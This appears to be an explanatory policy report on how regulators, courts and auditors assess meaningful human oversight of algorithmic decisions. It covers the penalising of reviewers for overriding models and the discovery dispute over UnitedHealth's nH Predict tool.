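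The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on human intervention under Article 22 in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes a four-part framework that applies to organizations in every sector and requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use. A nurse's knowledge that a patient can't climb stairs would be one such factor. According to its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the authority drew on research, a few court decisions and its staff's experience. It also discussed the draft with other European data protection authorities, which may make them more likely to take a similar view.

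The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives the most attention to override logs. In its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, it asks organizations to analyze how often reviewers accept or reject a system's outputs, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they genuinely assessed the outputs, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put a similar test into UK law, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it.

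The ICO would see a 99% agreement rate as a reason to ask questions, even though a manager who scores reviewers on agreement would see it as good performance. The log an employer uses to award a reviewer's bonus could later be used against the employer.

None of the three authorities seems to address agreement scoring by name. The EDPS comes closest, because its guidance on explicit consequences covers losing a bonus for overriding a model. The ICO's advice shows that a simple ban on tracking overrides would be a mistake, because an organization has to count them to find out whether its review works.

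### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. These duties will apply even when a person makes the final decision. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

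Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The organization must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. An organization that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU had planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026 but postponed them earlier that year. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes the law lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

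Neither article addresses how an employer may evaluate reviewers or sets a minimum share of model errors that they must catch. A regulator could argue that reviewers lack the necessary authority or support if they lose pay for overriding the model. The employer could reply that Article 26 requires it to assign qualified people, and that it may manage their performance like any other employee's. The regulator's argument seems stronger when reviewers lose pay even for correct overrides, and weaker when the employer penalizes only overrides that independent experts have found to be wrong.

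If an employer rates reviewers once a year but deletes its logs after six months, as the log rule allows, the logs for half the decisions behind a rating may be gone by the time anyone challenges it. The logs record what the system did but may not show who overrode it or why, in which case an inspector would need records from the employer's case-management software.

The AI Act also classifies AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. A spreadsheet that calculates agreement rates is unlikely to count as AI. But if an employer used a model to judge reviewers' work, that model could need human oversight of its own.

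### US rules on human involvement

California's privacy regulations define human involvement in more detail than the GDPR. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care, must disclose this and in many cases let people opt out. These rules do not apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

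A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial, as ProPublica reported of Cigna's reviewers, would almost certainly fail this definition's requirement to analyze information. Agreement scoring is harder to assess under the definition, because a reviewer might read everything, understand the output, have formal authority to change it, and still accept an error to protect a rating. The regulations don't mention ratings or pay.

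A separate California law, SB 1120 (the Physicians Make Decisions Act), has barred health insurers since January 2025 from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can't rely only on data about groups of patients, so a forecast based on similar patients wouldn't be enough. Regulators may inspect the software.

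SB 1120 would probably not help most people in Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. Federal rules require a physician or another qualified professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that under these rules an insurer may consider software's prediction of the length of a stay but can't end care because of that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition.

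An insurer could follow that rule in every case and still score its case managers on how closely patients' stays match the forecast. Each patient would get a reassessment, but case managers who needed shorter stays to meet a target would have a reason to look harder for evidence that a patient was ready to leave.

Other federal insurance rules do regulate reviewers' incentives. Under the Affordable Care Act's rules on claims and appeals, most employer and individual health plans can't hire, pay, promote or dismiss people based on how likely they are to support a denial. Insurers that run Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, can't pay care reviewers in a way that encourages them to deny or cut short necessary treatment. Neither rule covers Medicare Advantage.

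Both rules target a preference for denials, not agreement with a model, but for some models, rewarding agreement also rewards denials. Cigna's PXDX system sent doctors only claims it had marked for denial, so a doctor's agreement rate would have equaled their denial rate, and a reward for agreement would have been a reward for denying claims. If a model also recommends approvals, a reviewer can lose points by denying a claim the model would approve, and a court would have to look at which disagreements lowered reviewers' ratings.

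### Ben Green's critique and replies to it

In a survey of human oversight policies published in a journal in 2022, Ben Green argues that requirements like these can do harm. He concludes from the evidence that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies call for. Requiring review can then legitimize a flawed tool, because an agency can adopt the tool and point to the reviewer as a safeguard. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved its output.

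Agreement scoring strengthens Green's argument because it lets an employer advertise reviewers' power to override the model while penalizing them for using it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

One reply is that oversight can work under better conditions. The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to act on their own judgment, and intentions that fit the role. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County showed that people can sometimes catch a tool's errors when they have better information than the tool uses. But many employers don't provide such conditions, and a law that requires only a reviewer's presence won't make them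 do so.

Reviewers with good working conditions may still lack the intentions that society wants. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals working on hiring or lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Removing an agreement score wouldn't change what employees think their company wants.

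Johann Laux (2023) accepts much of Green's pessimism but draws a different conclusion. He proposes designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be biased, mistaken or too close to the organization they oversee. Oversight roles would have time limits, several people would share important decisions, and organizations would publish the results of tests of their oversight. People affected by a decision could go to court. His proposal extends Green's more than it rebuts it, because both make an organization justify its system and produce evidence.

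Correcting errors is only one of the roles Crootof, Kaminski and Price list for a human, so an agency may want a reviewer for another purpose, such as hearing objections. But the agency should then say so, and shouldn't count the reviewer as protection against the model's mistakes.

Even good reviewers can have too many cases. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that the review that laws such as Article 14 rely on is possible only if

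V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs to review in a given period, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' available time. Ten reviewers who each have six hours a day can check 300 files if each file takes 12 minutes. If 600 files arrive, the reviewers must skip half of them or spend six minutes on each. Naito cites research on patent examiners in which promotions that reduced the time for each application led to less searching, more approvals and, on average, less valid patents.

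If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers adds only about 2.6 years before the work exceeds their capacity. Naito therefore favors limiting how much work reaches reviewers. The result is theoretical and relies on assumed growth rates. It applies to fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can use AI to submit more material. A hospital that controls its own caseload may keep up. Still, a regulator who approves a review process at one volume should check it again when the volume doubles.

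Green's critique is most persuasive against laws that accept a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. None of the rules above clearly requires an organization to show how many errors its reviewers catch. The critique would be less persuasive against a law that did, because nominal oversight would fail that test.

### The evidence that patients sought from UnitedHealth

The lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* shows how a court can examine reviewers' incentives. The patients and families who sued say the company used nH Predict, naviHealth's length-of-stay algorithm, instead of medical professionals to deny care. In 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the company's contracts with its members, in which it promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

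Reviewers' pay and ratings matter to that promise. The patients' lawyers, Karen Riebel and colleagues, alleged in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that care coordinators, the employees who work most directly with nH Predict, "are evaluated directly on their adherence" to its outputs. They asked for documents on performance reviews, bonuses, length-of-stay measures and discipline.

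UnitedHealth objected in *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant, because only physicians, whom it calls medical directors, decide that care isn't medically necessary, and these physicians don't rely on nH Predict. It had agreed to hand over the criteria for evaluating medical directors who handle nursing-home stays, and documents showing that their pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

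UnitedHealth Group's description of what coordinators do also weakens the objection. A coordinator uses nH Predict to help choose the date for reviewing a stay. At that review, the coordinator either authorizes more time or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators therefore decide which patients get more days without a physician's review. A target that made them refer more patients would put more patients at risk of a denial, even if every physician ignored the forecast.

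The promised documents on medical directors' pay couldn't rule out agreement scoring either, because a company can reward physicians for matching a model without counting how many requests they deny. To rule it out, the patients' lawyers would need to see every measure used in the physicians' evaluations.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins settled most of the dispute on March 9, 2026. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce the requested evaluation, pay and discipline documents for post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors who make care recommendations, back to November 2017. UnitedHealth had argued that records from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict for its own Medicare Advantage members, were irrelevant. Elkins reasoned that a change in incentives, discipline or evaluations when the company adopted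 the tool was directly relevant to the claims.

Her order also required UnitedHealth to produce documents about its AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict and identify the board's members. The company had to name the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 people in the proposed class. This lets the patients' lawyers compare official policy with what employees remember.

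Elkins refused some requests. She found no sufficient reason to hand over disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees, many of whom had nothing to do with the claims. She also didn't require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. Without that material, the patients' lawyers can still investigate whether the company rewarded agreement with the forecasts, but they will find it harder to work out how often the forecasts were wrong.

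The records may still not show all the pressure on staff. UnitedHealth Group told the court that naviHealth had 2,300 clinicians and kept personnel records in at least three database systems, with no central store it could search by keyword. Managers' notes aren't part of those records, so a personnel file may not show an informal reprimand or the reason for a dismissal.

UnitedHealth initially had 21 days to produce the documents. The court then moved the deadline to April 29 (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*) and later allowed another short delay (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the documents won't be publicly available, but the case may still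 reveal how insurers use such tools.

The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. At a hearing on September 1, Elkins allowed the company to amend its defense, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients say that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review they were promised. UnitedHealth's amended defense would counter this claim with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

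Elkins also gave the patients until October 14 to name their experts and told both sides to propose other new deadlines. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case was to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Both dates may have changed since the September hearing.

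### Outside auditors at AI companies

An auditor can check what a company rewards sooner than a lawsuit can reveal it, because lawsuits are slow and usually start after someone has been harmed. The White House said in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

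The commitments are voluntary, and it isn't clear whether the auditors will examine how companies evaluate the people who check AI outputs. If a company tells its auditor that employees approve an agent's risky actions, the auditor should find out whether those employees can refuse without hurting their ratings. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticize it, so a regulator should be able to see the auditor's evidence as well as its conclusions.

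### Records an inspector should request

A regulator, a court and an auditor would need similar records, but their powers to obtain them differ. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand any information it needs for its work, whereas the patients in the UnitedHealth case had to persuade a judge that each kind of record was relevant.

| Record | What to request | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
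| Scorecards and dashboards | Every version and formula, starting before the model came into use | Agreement under another name, such as "variance", "adherence" or "consistency" |
| Bonus and promotion rules | Weights, thresholds, exceptions and caseload targets | How much a reviewer loses by overriding a wrong output, or by taking time to check it |
| Override logs by reviewer | The model's version and output, the reviewer's first and final decisions, times, reasons and later changes by a manager | Sudden changes after a new target, and overrides that managers reversed |
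| Discipline after overrides | Warnings, retraining, performance plans and dismissals, with managers' notes and messages | Penalties for overrides that were right |
| Test results | Seeded-error tests and blind reviews, including those the company abandoned, with the cases and answer keys | Catch rates and false override rates, and whether anyone acted on poor results |

The company can replace reviewers' names with codes, as long as each person has the same code in every record. Otherwise, an inspector might have complete records of overrides and dismissals but be unable to tell whether the dismissed reviewers had been right. The inspector should also ask the company to stop deleting logs as soon as the inquiry begins.

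With the linked records, an inspector can check what happens to reviewers who make the right decision. Suppose independent experts identify 200 overrides and 200 acceptances that were all correct. If 40 of the overrides led to a warning or a lower rating, compared with 2 of the acceptances, reviewers were being penalized for disagreeing with the model even when it was wrong. If the company explains that managers question overrides more often because they are unusual, that could justify extra questions, but not a lower rating after the answers showed that the reviewer was right.
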